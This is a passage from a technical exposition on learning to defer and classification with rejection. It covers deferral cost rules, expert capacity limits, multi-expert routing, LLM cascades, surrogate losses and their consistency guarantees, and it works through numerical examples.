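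An expert's mistake may also cost more or less than the model's. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, allow for this with a deferral cost of α·1{m ≠ y} + β, where β is the fee and α is the weight of an expert's error. The rule then defers when

α(1 − e(x)) + β < 1 − q(x)

If colleagues catch half of a doctor's mistakes before they do harm, for instance, α might be 0.5.

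When some errors do more harm than others, the model should defer if the expert's fee plus the expected harm of the expert's answer is less than the expected harm of the model's own best answer. The expert's accuracy alone is not enough to decide this. In the pneumonia example, a missed case counts as 1 unit of harm and a false alarm as 0.2. For a patient with a 30% chance of pneumonia, the model's best answer is "pneumonia", with an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Suppose two doctors each charge a fee of 0.05 and are each correct for 90% of such patients. If the first doctor's mistakes are all missed cases, the total for deferring is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so the model should keep the case. If the second doctor's mistakes are all false alarms, the total is only 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, and the model should defer.

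Delay also adds to the cost of deferring. An hour's wait matters little for a routine scan but a great deal for a suspected stroke, so f should be a function of x. f can also depend on the expert's workload, since Saketos and colleagues prove that in their model the cost of one more deferral never falls as the expert's queue grows.

Then there is the cost of deciding. Sampling k answers from a small model to measure its confidence costs k small-model calls on every query, including those it keeps. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate that if a large-model call costs γ times as much as a small one and the system escalates a share s of queries, routing is cheaper than always using the large model only when

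γ > k / (1 − s)

With ten samples per query from the small model and a 30% escalation rate, the cascade saves money only if the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much per call as the small one. In one of their pairs, the large model is about 12 times the size of the small one. If cost is proportional to size, that cascade saves money only when it escalates fewer than one query in six. The sampling cost is the same whether the system keeps a query or defers it, so it doesn't change the optimal threshold, but it can make the cascade not worth running.

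### A limit on deferrals acts as a price

An expert may be cheap per case but able to handle only so many. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, study a system that may defer at most a share b of its cases. They prove that the best rule compares the model's expected loss minus the expert's with a single threshold t. With a fee as well, the rule is to defer when

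e(x) − (f + t) > q(x)

Limiting the share of cases deferred to b has the same effect as adding t to the fee. If the share of cases worth deferring is already below b, t is 0. Otherwise t rises until the share falls to b. Room for one more deferral reduces the total loss by t, so a clinic can compare t with the cost of hiring another radiologist.

A confidence threshold that is optimal when the expert can take every deferred case may no longer be optimal when the expert's capacity is limited. Suppose the expert in the three-type example gets 70% of type C right instead of 50%. After the fee, deferring a case now saves 0.17 for type B and 0.10 for type C, so without a limit the system should defer both types, which a confidence threshold can do. If the expert can take only 25% of cases, the system should defer all of type B, which saves 0.0425 per case overall. Any t between 0.10 and 0.17 produces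 this result. A confidence rule would instead defer all of type C first and fill the remaining 10% with type B, saving only 0.032.

As with a cap on rejections, ties may require randomising. If the expert can take only 20% of cases, the system should set t at 0.17 and defer each type B case with probability 0.8. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) uses the same method for a spending limit, mixing a cheaper and a more expensive strategy to spend exactly the budget.

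Charusaie and Samadi (2024) prove in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* that finding the best deterministic rule, one that doesn't randomise, under a limit on deferrals is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. When inputs come in groups of different sizes, choosing which groups to defer is like packing a bag with the most valuable items that fit. The difficulty disappears if no single input makes up a noticeable share of cases.

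Charusaie and Samadi's own solution allows randomising and extends to other constraints, such as a limit on the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. Each constraint has its own multiplier, which sets how heavily that constraint counts. They point out that a fair classifier and a fair expert don't necessarily make a fair system, so the constraint has to apply to the final decisions.

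When expert capacity is scarce, the way queries are ranked also affects who gets the expert. Hossen and colleagues ranked queries in all four languages by a single confidence score and found that the share escalated to the larger model differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Giving each language the same quota removed the difference while reducing overall accuracy only slightly. Equal quotas don't guarantee equal accuracy, though, because the larger model may help more in one language than in another.

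These thresholds assume that the expert's error rate, e(x), stays the same however many cases the expert takes, which may not be true of a person who gets tired.

### The expert's private information

Because e(x) is an average, the expert's accuracy can vary widely among cases with the same x. Suppose a model is right about 75% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray. Half of these patients have a medical history on file. A doctor is right about 99% of that half and 60% of the others, which averages to 79.5%. With a fee of 0.05, the expected loss is 0.255 for deferring and 0.25 for keeping, so the model should keep all of these patients.

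Suppose x now also includes whether a history is on file. If the model is equally accurate on both groups, it should defer the patients with a history, at an expected loss of 0.06 each, and handle the others itself, at 0.25 each. The average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.155. The rule uses only whether the doctor has a history, not its contents, which may be private.

The average has to be of the expert's accuracy, not of the expert's answers. Okati and colleagues show the difference for squared error, where replacing varied answers m with their mean μ understates the loss:

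E[(m − y)²] = (μ − y)² + Var(m)

If the true value is 5 and half of the experts say 0 while the other half say 10, their mean answer is correct, but every individual answer has a squared error of 25. The same happens with labels. If 60% of doctors give the correct diagnosis for a type of scan, the majority answer is always right, but a system that defers to one doctor at random is right only 60% of the time.

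### Several experts

With several experts, the rule chooses the one with the lowest total cost. Number the experts 1 to J, and count the model as expert 0, with no fee and accuracy q(x). The optimal choice is

j*(x) = argmin_j [ f_j + 1 − e_j(x) ]

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, also give each expert's mistakes a separate weight. For language models, *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) derives the same rule with f_j equal to λ times the cost of model j. The multiplier λ depends on the budget. With an unlimited budget, λ is 0 and every query goes to the model most likely to answer it correctly.

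Adding a specialist to the original three-type example shows how the work divides. The specialist charges 0.15 and is right on 97% of type A, 98% of type B and 90% of type C:

| Type | Cost of keeping | Cost of first expert | Cost of specialist | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.18 | keep |
| B | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.17 | first expert |
| C | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 | specialist |

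The average cost falls from 0.130 to 0.100. The specialist is the most accurate on every type but should see only type C, because the extra accuracy on the other types is worth less than the fee.

The formula assumes that the system goes straight to the chosen expert. In a cascade, the operator pays for each model tried, and the value of escalating depends on what may happen at later stages. Bouchard shows that at an optimum with thresholds strictly inside their range, the expected gain in accuracy per unit of further spending is the same at every threshold. If the gain were higher at one threshold, the operator could improve accuracy for the same money by escalating more there and less elsewhere.

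In Bouchard's experiments with a pool of eight models, allowing cascades of more than two models did not improve results in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 percentage points. With simulated scores that detected each model's own mistakes very well, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks, but the benefit disappeared when the scores also reflected shared difficulty.

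## Surrogate losses that train both parts together

The rule e(x) − f > q(x) determines when to defer if both accuracies are known. A learner has only triples (x, y, m) from which to find a classifier and a deferral rule. Finding the pair with the lowest system loss on the training data is impractical for realistic models.

### Why training needs a substitute for the system loss

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The system loss gives no such direction because, as a function of the weights, it consists of flat steps, where the gradient is 0. Suppose a network scores each option and takes the one with the highest score. For an X-ray that shows pneumonia, it gives 1.2 to "healthy", 0.9 to "pneumonia" and 0.4 to deferring, so it keeps the case and gets it wrong, for a loss of 1. Raising the score for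 "pneumonia" to 1.0 would be an improvement, but the loss stays at 1 until that score passes 1.2, when it drops to 0. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the system loss is computationally hard to optimise, which rules out searching through the steps instead.

The usual solution is a surrogate loss, a continuous function of the scores that training minimises in place of the system loss. Many surrogates are also convex in the scores, so any local minimum is also global. With a linear model, training can find this minimum efficiently. A deep network has no such guarantee, because the loss is not convex in its weights.

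A surrogate can look reasonable and still have its minimum in the wrong place. Mozannar and Sontag show this for a loss that extends the one Madras and colleagues used to more than two labels. Let ρ be the probability that the network gives to deferring, and s_y the probability that its classifier gives to the true label. The loss on one example is

(1 − ρ) · (−log s_y) + ρ · 1{m ≠ y}

This loss resembles the system loss, but with a smooth penalty for the classifier's mistakes. For a given x, the classifier does best by reporting the true class probabilities. The average loss is then (1 − ρ)·H(x) + ρ·(1 − e(x)), where H(x) is the entropy of those probabilities, which measures the label's uncertainty, and 1 − e(x) is the expert's error rate. Whenever H(x) is greater than the expert's error rate, the loss is lowest at ρ = 1, which means always deferring. Deferral should instead depend on how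 the expert's error rate compares with the classifier's.

In the three-type example, with two labels and no fee, the model is wrong on 5% of type A cases and the expert on 10%, so the system should leave these cases to the model. But the entropy of a 95/5 split is 0.199, which exceeds the expert's error rate of 0.10, so minimising this loss sends type A to the expert. It also sends type B (0.611 against 0.08) and type C (0.688 against 0.50). The system therefore defers every case, with an average loss of 0.155, compared with 0.1175 for the best rule.

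In practice, a related loss failed in the opposite direction. Mozannar and Sontag tested their implementation of Madras and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who recognised the first k classes perfectly and guessed on the others. As the network memorised its training images, its loss fell towards 0 while the expert's stayed the same. For k below 8, the trained system almost never deferred.

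### What Bayes consistency promises

Bayes consistency rules out misplaced minima of the kind in the entropy example. Write S(h, r) for the expected surrogate loss of a classifier and a deferral rule, L(h, r) for their expected system loss, and S* and L* for the lowest values that any functions of x can reach. The surrogate is Bayes-consistent if, for every distribution of cases and every sequence of pairs (h₁, r₁), (h₂, r₂), …,

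S(hₙ, rₙ) → S* implies L(hₙ, rₙ) → L*

In words, driving the surrogate to its minimum also drives the system loss to its minimum.

Allowing all functions of x makes the property easier to check, because one can minimise the surrogate separately at each x, as in the derivation of Chow's rule. To prove it, one fixes x, averages the surrogate over the labels and expert answers possible at that x, finds the scores that minimise this average, and checks that they lead to the same decision as the Bayes-optimal rule. The entropy example fails this check at type A. The guarantee is also limited, because it concerns the limit and the class of all functions, while a real model belongs to a smaller class and does not reach the minimum.

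### Reject-option losses for two labels

The early consistent surrogates were for rejecting at a fixed cost d. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, considered two labels, +1 and −1, and a model with a single score g(x). The sign of the score gives the label, and the system rejects when the score is close to 0. Their loss depends on z = y·g(x), which is positive when the label is right:

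- if z < 0, the loss is 1 − z·(1 − d)/d;
- if z is between 0 and 1, the loss is 1 − z;
- if z ≥ 1, the loss is 0.

This is the hinge loss of support vector machines, a standard method for separating two classes, with a steeper slope for wrong answers. With d = 0.2, the slope is 4 on the wrong side and 1 on the right side. Suppose a patient is positive with probability p. A score g between 0 and 1 has an average loss of

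p(1 − g) + (1 − p)(1 + 4g) = 1 + (4 − 5p)g

If p is above 0.8, this falls as g rises, and the best score is 1. If p is between 0.5 and 0.8, the best score is 0. The pattern is symmetric for p below 0.5, so rejecting whenever the score is between −0.5 and 0.5 reproduces Chow's rule. Bartlett and Wegkamp prove that minimising the expected surrogate also minimises the true expected cost. The surrogate approaches its minimum faster when few cases have probabilities close to d or 1 − d. These values matter because the best score jumps there, as the example shows.

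Any cut-off between 0 and 1 would in theory work as well as 0.5, but Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) report in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* that the choice strongly affects performance in practice. They also note that d appears in the loss, so a bank that changes its reject cost has to retrain its model. Smooth losses such as the logistic loss avoid both problems because p can be recovered from their best score, and only the cut-off depends on d.

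### A separate rejector

All these methods reject according to the size of the classifier's score. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in *Learning with Rejection* (2016) that this is too restrictive when the classifier comes from a limited class of functions. Suppose the input is a single blood measurement x. Below 2, patients are equally likely to be positive or negative; between 2 and 5, every patient is negative; and above 5, every patient is positive. The best linear classifier has the score x − 5. The system should reject everyone below 2, but a rule that rejects small scores will first reject a patient at 4.9, who is easy to classify but closer to the boundary. A separate function r(x) = x − 2 solves the problem if the system rejects whenever r(x) ≤ 0.

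Cortes and colleagues therefore train two functions together, a classifier h and a rejector r. The system makes an error when y·h(x) ≤ 0 and r(x) > 0. If both conditions hold, r(x) − y·h(x) must be positive, and so a function of this difference can bound the error from above. The surrogate is

Φ( (α/2)·(r(x) − y·h(x)) ) + d·Ψ( −β·r(x) )

where Φ and Ψ are convex functions, such as the exponential, that are at least 1 when their argument is at least 0. The positive constants α and β determine how strongly the classifier's mistakes count against rejections, and the surrogate is consistent only if they have the right ratio.

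For a version that uses hinge functions and takes the larger of the two terms instead of their sum, the right values are α = 1 and β = 1/(1 − 2d). Cortes and colleagues also show that, for this version, the excess system loss is at most 1/((1 − d)(1 − 2d)) times the excess surrogate loss. With d = 0.2, a pair within 0.01 of the lowest surrogate loss is within 0.021 of the lowest system loss. With d = 0.4 the factor is 8.3, and it grows without limit as d approaches 0.5, where rejecting is no better than guessing. *Boosting with Abstention*, a companion paper by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, presents the exponential version with an algorithm that adds a simple classifier and a simple rejector at each round of training.

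### The obstacle with three or more labels

Ni and colleagues tried to extend this approach to K labels. In a borderline case, q(x) is exactly 1 − d, so predicting and rejecting have the same expected loss. For the trained rejector to switch at the right place, the average surrogate must have its minimum at r = 0 in every such case. With two labels, d determines both probabilities in a borderline case, so if d = 0.2 they are always 0.8 and 0.2. With three labels, they may be 0.8, 0.2 and 0, or 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Chow's rule uses only the largest probability, but the average surrogate also depends on how the remaining 0.2 is split.

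For two natural extensions with exponential functions, using α where the two-label formula above has α/2, the conditions on the constants are

β/α = 2·√((1 − d)/d)

β/α = (K − 2) + 2·√((K − 1)(1 − d)/d)

One value of β/α suits cases where a single other label has all the remaining probability, and another suits cases where that probability is spread evenly over the other labels. The two values are equal when K = 2. With d = 0.2 and three labels, they are 4 and 6.66 respectively, and either one leads to bad decisions in cases it doesn't suit. If β/α is 4, a system that minimizes the surrogate rejects a patient whose diagnoses have probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, although Chow's rule accepts any patient whose most likely diagnosis has a probability above 0.80. If β/α is 6.66, the system accepts a patient for whom two diagnoses are equally likely and the third is impossible.

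Ni and colleagues prove a similar failure for logistic functions. More generally, they show that the slope of the average surrogate at r = 0 must be zero for every borderline case, however the remaining probability is divided. They conclude that consistency is much harder to achieve with many labels, but leave open whether any surrogate with a separate rejector achieves it. Mozannar and Sontag later overstated this result when they wrote that Ni and colleagues had shown consistency to be impossible.

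*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) identifies a technical condition that a surrogate must meet and constructs Bayes-consistent surrogates that meet it. Some train the classifier and rejector together, while others first train the classifier with an ordinary loss and then fit a rejector to it. On three image datasets, fitting the rejector afterwards consistently did better than the best existing losses that treat rejection as an extra class, and training both together did about as well as those losses.

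Ni and colleagues chose a simpler approach, the plug-in rule, which takes its probabilities from an ordinary classifier trained with a loss such as cross-entropy. This approach is consistent for any number of labels and did better than the separate rejector in their experiments.

Deferring to a fallible expert makes the separate rejector harder to use even with two labels. Mozannar and Sontag adapted the exponential surrogate to this problem and found that β can no longer be a constant. Without a fee, and with α = 1, it has to be

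β(x) = √( e(x) / (1 − e(x)) )

which is 3.4 for type B and 1 for type C. A learner would need to know the expert's accuracy on each kind of case before training the rule that depends on it.

### Deferral as an extra class

Another approach is to let the model choose among K + 1 options: the K labels and deferring. Cortes and colleagues considered a similar approach for rejection but decided against it because rejection is not a class. No X-ray has "reject" as its true label, so there is no natural distribution over the extended set of labels. Mozannar and Sontag construct such a distribution from the expert's record.

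Suppose we have 100 type B cases with the expert's answers. The more probable of the two labels is correct in 70 cases, and the expert is right in 92. We enter each case in a new training set once with its true label, and a second time with the label "defer" if the expert was right. The new set has 70 entries for the more probable label, 30 for the other label and 92 for "defer". The most common entry is always the option most likely to be right, and an ordinary classifier trained on these 192 entries learns that "defer" is the most common label for this kind of input. For 100 type A cases, the counts would be 95, 5 and 90, so the classifier would choose the first label.

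Written as a loss, the construction needs no copying. The model has K + 1 scores g₁(x), …, g_{K+1}(x), and the softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to 1:

s_i = exp(g_i) / Σ_j exp(g_j)

The Mozannar–Sontag loss on a triple (x, y, m) is

ℓ(x, y, m) = −log s_y − 1{m = y} · log s_{K+1}

The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for the true label, plus a term that applies only when the expert is right and shrinks as the share for deferring grows. The system takes the option with the largest share and defers if that is option K + 1.

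To find the minimum, fix x and average over the labels and expert answers that can occur there. The class probabilities p_k are those from Chow's rule, which many papers write as η_k. The term −log s_y averages to −Σ p_k·log s_k. The average of 1{m = y} is the probability that the expert is right, which is e by definition. The average loss is therefore

A = −Σ_k p_k · log s_k − e · log s_{K+1}

with the sum running over the K labels. Raising the score g_i raises log s_i at the rate 1 − s_i and lowers the logarithm of every other share at the rate s_i. Since the weights p_k and e add up to 1 + e, the derivatives are

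- for each label i: ∂A/∂g_i = (1 + e)·s_i − p_i
- for deferring: ∂A/∂g_{K+1} = (1 + e)·s_{K+1} − e

Setting them to zero gives the optimal shares:

s_i = p_i / (1 + e) for each label, and s_{K+1} = e / (1 + e)

The shares add up to 1, as required. A is convex in the scores, so this point is the global minimum. If a label has probability 0, its share approaches 0 as its score falls without limit.

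The optimal shares all have the same denominator, so they can be compared by their numerators. Among the labels, the most probable one has the largest share, and it is also the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer. The system defers when deferring has the largest share overall, which happens when e(x) > q(x), where q(x) is the largest p_k(x). This is the optimal deferral rule without a fee, and the loss is therefore Bayes-consistent.

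For the three types, with two labels each and no fee, the optimal shares are:

| Type | More probable label | Other label | Deferring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.026 | 0.474 | keep |
| B | 0.365 | 0.156 | 0.479 | defer |
| C | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.333 | keep |

For type B, for example, the shares are 0.70/1.92, 0.30/1.92 and 0.92/1.92. The more probable label has almost the same share in types B and C, although the model is right 70% of the time on type B and 55% on type C. These shares are useful for choosing between options, but they don't measure the model's accuracy.

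Mozannar and Sontag also prove that the loss is an upper bound on the system loss. If the system makes a mistake, whether by choosing the wrong label or by deferring to an expert who is wrong, the option it chose has at least as large a share as the true label. The true label's share is then at most ½, so −log s_y is at least 1 when the logarithm is base 2. With natural logarithms, −log ½ is only about 0.69, so the bound holds only after dividing the loss by that number. Changing the base multiplies the loss by a constant, so it doesn't affect the consistency result.

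### The loss in use

The method adds one output to an existing network and changes the loss function. For CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag used an image network with eleven outputs. They compared it with a method that trains one network to classify and another to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers when the second is more confident. That method is also Bayes-consistent. The joint method was about one percentage point more accurate, averaged over the values of k, the number of classes the simulated expert knew.

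The difference was much larger with little data. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, the joint method reached 70.1% accuracy and the two networks reached 62.3%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this partly to the joint method having only one network to train. Both methods are consistent, so consistency can't explain the gap. The joint method also deferred far more often, which suited a classifier that had learned little. Its classifier handled 36% of cases, compared with 73% for the two networks.

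They also tried a variant that multiplies the label term by a constant α when the expert is right. Setting α below 1 puts less weight on classifying cases that the expert can handle. For most values of k, α = 0.5 gave slightly better accuracy on CIFAR-10 than α = 1. But the loss is consistent only when α = 1. If the expert's errors on type A don't depend on the label, α = 0.5 reduces the weight of the more probable label from 0.95 to 0.52, while the weight of deferring stays at 0.90. A model that minimizes this loss therefore defers cases on which its classifier is more accurate than the expert. The variant worked with a simulated expert who was either perfect or guessing, a setting in which deferring whenever the expert is good loses little accuracy.

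### Adding a fee

The loss above charges nothing for the expert's time. Mozannar and Sontag derive it from a more general loss that accepts any set of costs. Let c(i) be the cost of choosing option i on a particular example, for the K labels and for deferring. The cost-weighted loss is

−Σ_i ( max_j c(j) − c(i) ) · log s_i

with the sum over all K + 1 options. Each option has a weight equal to the amount it saves compared with the worst option. The worst option has weight 0, and no weight is negative, so the loss is convex in the scores.

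With a fee f below 1, a wrong label costs 1 and deferring costs f if the expert is right and 1 + f if not. This gives the following weights:

| Option | Weight if the expert is right | Weight if the expert is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True label | 1 | 1 + f |
| Each other label | 0 | f |
| Deferring | 1 − f | 0 |

When f is 0, the weights are those of the original loss. Averaged over the cases at x, label k has weight p_k + f(1 − e) and deferring has weight e(1 − f). The derivatives work as before, so each option's optimal share is its average weight divided by the total. The system defers when e(1 − f) > q + f(1 − e), which simplifies to

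e − f > q

For type B with a fee of 0.05, the weights are 0.704, 0.304 and 0.874, and the shares are 0.374, 0.162 and 0.464, so the system still defers. The fee changes the decision on a type where the model is right 88% of the time and the expert 90%. Without the fee, the system defers because deferring has a weight of 0.90, against 0.88 for keeping the case. With the fee, the weights are 0.855 for deferring and 0.885 for keeping the case, so the system keeps it.

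The proof doesn't depend on these particular costs. At any x, the average of max_j c(j) is the same for every option, so the option with the lowest expected cost gets the largest share. The same loss therefore also works when a missed pneumonia costs five times as much as a false alarm, or when a fee varies from case to case.

### Later families of losses

Later work kept the K + 1 options and changed the loss on them. Mao and colleagues found a derivation that shows where the freedom lies. Let ŷ be the option chosen and c the cost of deferring on the example. Then the system loss equals

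1{ŷ ≠ y} + (1 − c)·1{ŷ ≠ K+1} − (1 − c)

The expression equals 0 for the right label, 1 for a wrong label and c for deferring. Its last term doesn't depend on the model, which leaves two ordinary classification errors, one with y as the target and one with "defer" as the target. Replacing each with a standard classification loss gives a surrogate for deferral, and using the logistic loss gives the Mozannar–Sontag loss. Mao derives a surrogate the same way for rejection at a constant cost.

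The formula requires c to be at most 1, or the weight 1 − c is negative. For example, if deferring carries a fee of 0.05 and the expert is wrong, c is 1.05 and the weight is −0.05. A logistic loss with a negative weight can fall without limit. Dividing the cost of deferring by 1.05 prevents this but slightly understates that cost relative to the model's own errors. The cost-weighted loss doesn't have this problem.

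The one-versus-all loss, which Verma and Nalisnick proposed in 2022, replaces the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no predictions. Each label's output estimates the probability that it is correct, and the deferral output estimates the probability that the expert is right. For type B, the optimal outputs are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.92, which don't need to sum to 1. The decision is the same as with the softmax, but each output can be read directly as a probability.

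Another change concerns examples on which the expert is right. There the Mozannar–Sontag loss pulls the true label and deferring in opposite directions, since their shares can't both be large. The best it can do on such an example is to give each a share of ½, and the loss is then 1.39 in natural logarithms even though either choice would be correct. In 2023 Mozannar and several co-authors proposed adding the two shares before taking the logarithm:

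−2·log( s_y + 1{m = y}·s_{K+1} )

This loss can reach 0 with any division between the two correct options. They introduced it to get a guarantee for limited model classes, and couldn't determine whether it was Bayes-consistent. Mao proved that it is, in a 2024 paper with Mohri and Zhong. That paper puts the loss into a wider family,

c·Ψ(s_y) + (1 − c)·Ψ(s_y + s_{K+1})

where Ψ is a function that doesn't increase as its argument rises. Choosing −log gives the 2023 loss, up to a factor of 2, when c is simply the expert's error. Choosing Ψ(t) = 1 − t gives a Bayes-consistent loss for any cost between 0 and 1, but this loss is not convex in the scores.

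With several experts, the model has one extra option for each. The loss used by Mao and colleagues has a term for the true label and one for each expert, weighted by 1 minus that expert's cost. With the logistic loss and no fees, the optimal shares have the denominator 1 + e₁ + … + e_J for J experts. If the specialist from the previous section, who is right on 98% of type B, joins the first expert, the shares are 0.241 and 0.103 for the labels, 0.317 for the first expert and 0.338 for the specialist, so the specialist gets the case. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extend the Ψ family to several experts. They also cover choosing among models that are already trained, where only the deferral rule needs training. This suits a company that can't afford to retrain a large classifier every time its experts change.

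Treating rejection as an extra class can require a more complex model than using a separate rejector. Mao and colleagues describe inputs spread evenly over a disc. On one side of a line, both labels are equally likely, and on the other side a second line separates them. A linear classifier and a separate linear rejector solve this problem exactly. With an extra class, the rejection score has to equal the larger of the two label scores minus r(x), the separate rejector's score. No linear function can do this, because taking the larger score creates a kink.

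### The premises of the theorem

The consistency proof for the Mozannar–Sontag loss uses five premises.

1. **The deferral rule does not affect which examples are in the training set.** The proof starts from an average over all the cases the system will meet. Training minimises an average over the examples in the dataset, and the two agree only if the dataset is a fair sample of those cases. Mozannar and Sontag's assumption of independent draws guarantees this.

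2. **Every example has a true label.** Both terms of the loss contain y. The label term −log s_y averages to −Σ p_k·log s_k because each label k occurs as the target in a fraction p_k of the examples at x. The deferral term needs y to determine whether the expert was right.

3. **Every example has the expert's answer.** The second weight in A is e(x) because the average of 1{m = y} runs over all the cases at x. The loss never uses the content of a wrong answer, so a record of whether the expert was right would be enough, but it has to exist for every example.

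4. **The expert and the fee are fixed.** When we differentiate A, we treat e as a constant that doesn't change with the scores, and the same goes for f in the cost-weighted version. The final comparison with the optimal rule also assumes that the expert is as accurate after training as in the data.

5. **Training reaches the surrogate's minimum over a rich enough class of functions.** The proof minimises the loss separately at each x, which requires a class that can assign any scores to one input without changing the scores of another. Setting the derivatives to zero then describes the trained model only if training gets to the minimum of the expected loss, which takes enough data as well as successful optimisation.

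## What consistency does not guarantee

The fifth premise can fail even when the first four hold, meaning that the training examples are a fair sample, each has a true label and the expert's answer, and the expert and the fee stay the same. The model may be too simple to represent the Bayes-optimal rule, or training may stop well short of the surrogate's minimum. Even a system that makes nearly optimal decisions can give a misleading estimate of how often the expert is right.

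### When the model is too simple

Mozannar and Sontag describe a problem with two groups of cases and two labels, in which the classifier and the deferral rule can each draw only a straight boundary. The expert is always right on the larger group. In one part of that group, a complicated curve separates the labels. In the other part, nothing in x separates them, so the expert must be using information the model lacks. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the labels well. A classifier trained alone minimises its average error over both groups and will probably separate the labels in neither. If the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together, the classifier can fit the smaller group while the deferral rule sends the larger one to the expert.

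The same thing can happen with a single input and four kinds of case:

| x | Share of cases | True label | Expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | negative | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20% | positive | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30% | negative | 1 |
| 4 | 30% | positive | 1 |

Suppose the classifier and the deferral rule each have a single cut-off, and the classifier must answer "positive" on one side of its cut-off and "negative" on the other. The most accurate classifier answers "positive" above 3.5 and is wrong only on cases where x = 2, which are 20% of the total. The best deferral rule for this classifier defers everything above 1.5. The expert gets half of the cases at x = 2 wrong, so the system errs on 10% of all cases. A classifier that answers "positive" above 1.5 is less accurate, because it is wrong on cases where x = 3, which are 30% of the total. But if the system defers everything above 2.5, the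 expert handles those cases and the system makes no mistakes.

Training the classifier and rejector together with the Mozannar–Sontag loss doesn't necessarily produce a better system than training them separately. The label term −log s_y applies to every example, including those the system will defer, so a simple classifier still trades accuracy on the cases it keeps for accuracy on the cases it defers. Mozannar and Sontag observed this on 200 random problems with two groups, ten inputs and a simulated expert who used the best linear rule for one group. With α = 0, which removes the label term whenever the expert is right, the system was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one whose classifier and model of the expert were trained separately. It did about as well as a system given each training example's group. With α = 1, the only consistent setting, joint training was no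 better than separate training.

### Realizable consistency

Realizable consistency is a guarantee for limited model classes. Let S*(H) be the lowest surrogate loss that any pair in a class H can reach. The surrogate is realizable-consistent for H if, whenever some pair in H has zero system loss, there is for every ε > 0 a δ > 0 such that

S(h, r) ≤ S*(H) + δ implies L(h, r) ≤ ε

for every pair (h, r) in H. Bayes consistency covers every distribution of cases but only the class of all functions. Realizable consistency covers a limited class but only the distributions on which that class can be perfect. Neither implies the other. The Mozannar–Sontag and one-versus-all losses are Bayes-consistent but not realizable-consistent. The loss extended from Madras and colleagues, which defers far too much in the three-type example, is realizable-consistent for linear models and neural networks.

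Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, designed the loss −2·log(s_y + 1{m = y}·s_{K+1}), with logarithms to base 2, to have this property. The first of the proof's two steps shows that the loss is never below the system loss. If the system makes a mistake on a case that the expert gets right, it has chosen a wrong label whose share is at least as large as the true label's and deferral's. The shares of the true label and deferral therefore add up to at most 2/3, so the loss is at least −2·log(2/3), or about 1.17. If the expert is wrong too, the true label has a share of at most ½ and the loss is at least 2.

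Second, suppose a pair in the class makes no mistakes. Multiplying all its scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged but pushes the share of each chosen option towards 1, so the surrogate loss approaches 0. The lowest surrogate loss in the class is then 0, and any pair whose surrogate loss is close to 0 must also have a system loss close to 0. This argument fails for the Mozannar–Sontag loss, which cannot approach 0 on examples where the expert is right.

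The 2023 loss is not convex in the scores, and this is hard to avoid. Mozannar and colleagues prove that even when a perfect linear classifier and linear deferral rule exist, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate noticeably below one half, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal. Few computer scientists believe they are. A convex surrogate that always found the perfect linear pair would contradict this result. The proof uses an expert who always answers "negative". A case is positive only if it lies on the right side of two boundaries, so the classifier has to learn one and the deferral rule the other, and learning both together is known to be hard. Without deferral, linear programming efficiently finds a perfect linear classifier if one exists. In practice, gradient descent on the 2023 loss did reach zero training error in problems with a perfect linear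 pair.

For linear models and moderate amounts of data, one can also minimise the system loss exactly. Mozannar and colleagues do this with a mixed-integer linear program, which uses yes-or-no variables for whether the system defers each example and whether the classifier gets it wrong. In a simulated problem with 1,000 training examples, where the lowest possible error was about 7.5%, the exact method had an error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the 2023 loss and 21.4% for the Mozannar–Sontag loss.

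Their comparison also shows that realizable consistency is worth little on its own. On simulated data with a perfect linear pair, training with the loss extended from Madras and colleagues gave 99.2% accuracy, compared with 97.9% for the 2023 loss and 89.1% for the Mozannar–Sontag loss. When there was no perfect pair, its accuracy fell to 77.4%, below both of the others.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong combine the two guarantees. For classes whose scores can be multiplied by any constant, their losses, c·Ψ(s_y) + (1 − c)·Ψ(s_y + s_{K+1}), are realizable-consistent if Ψ never increases, is positive at 2/3 and falls to 0 at 1. The value 2/3 comes from the argument about shares above. Both −log t and 1 − t meet these conditions, as does (1 − t^q)/q, which lies between them for q between 0 and 1.

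With a deferral fee f, however, the guarantee of realizable consistency covers only problems that the classifier can solve alone. Every deferral adds at least f to the loss, so a system with zero loss never defers.

### H-consistency bounds

An H-consistency bound holds for every distribution, including those on which the class cannot be perfect. For Ψ = −log and no fee, Mao, Mohri and Zhong prove that

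L(h) − L*(H) + M_L(H) ≤ √( 2·(S(h) − S*(H) + M_S(H)) )

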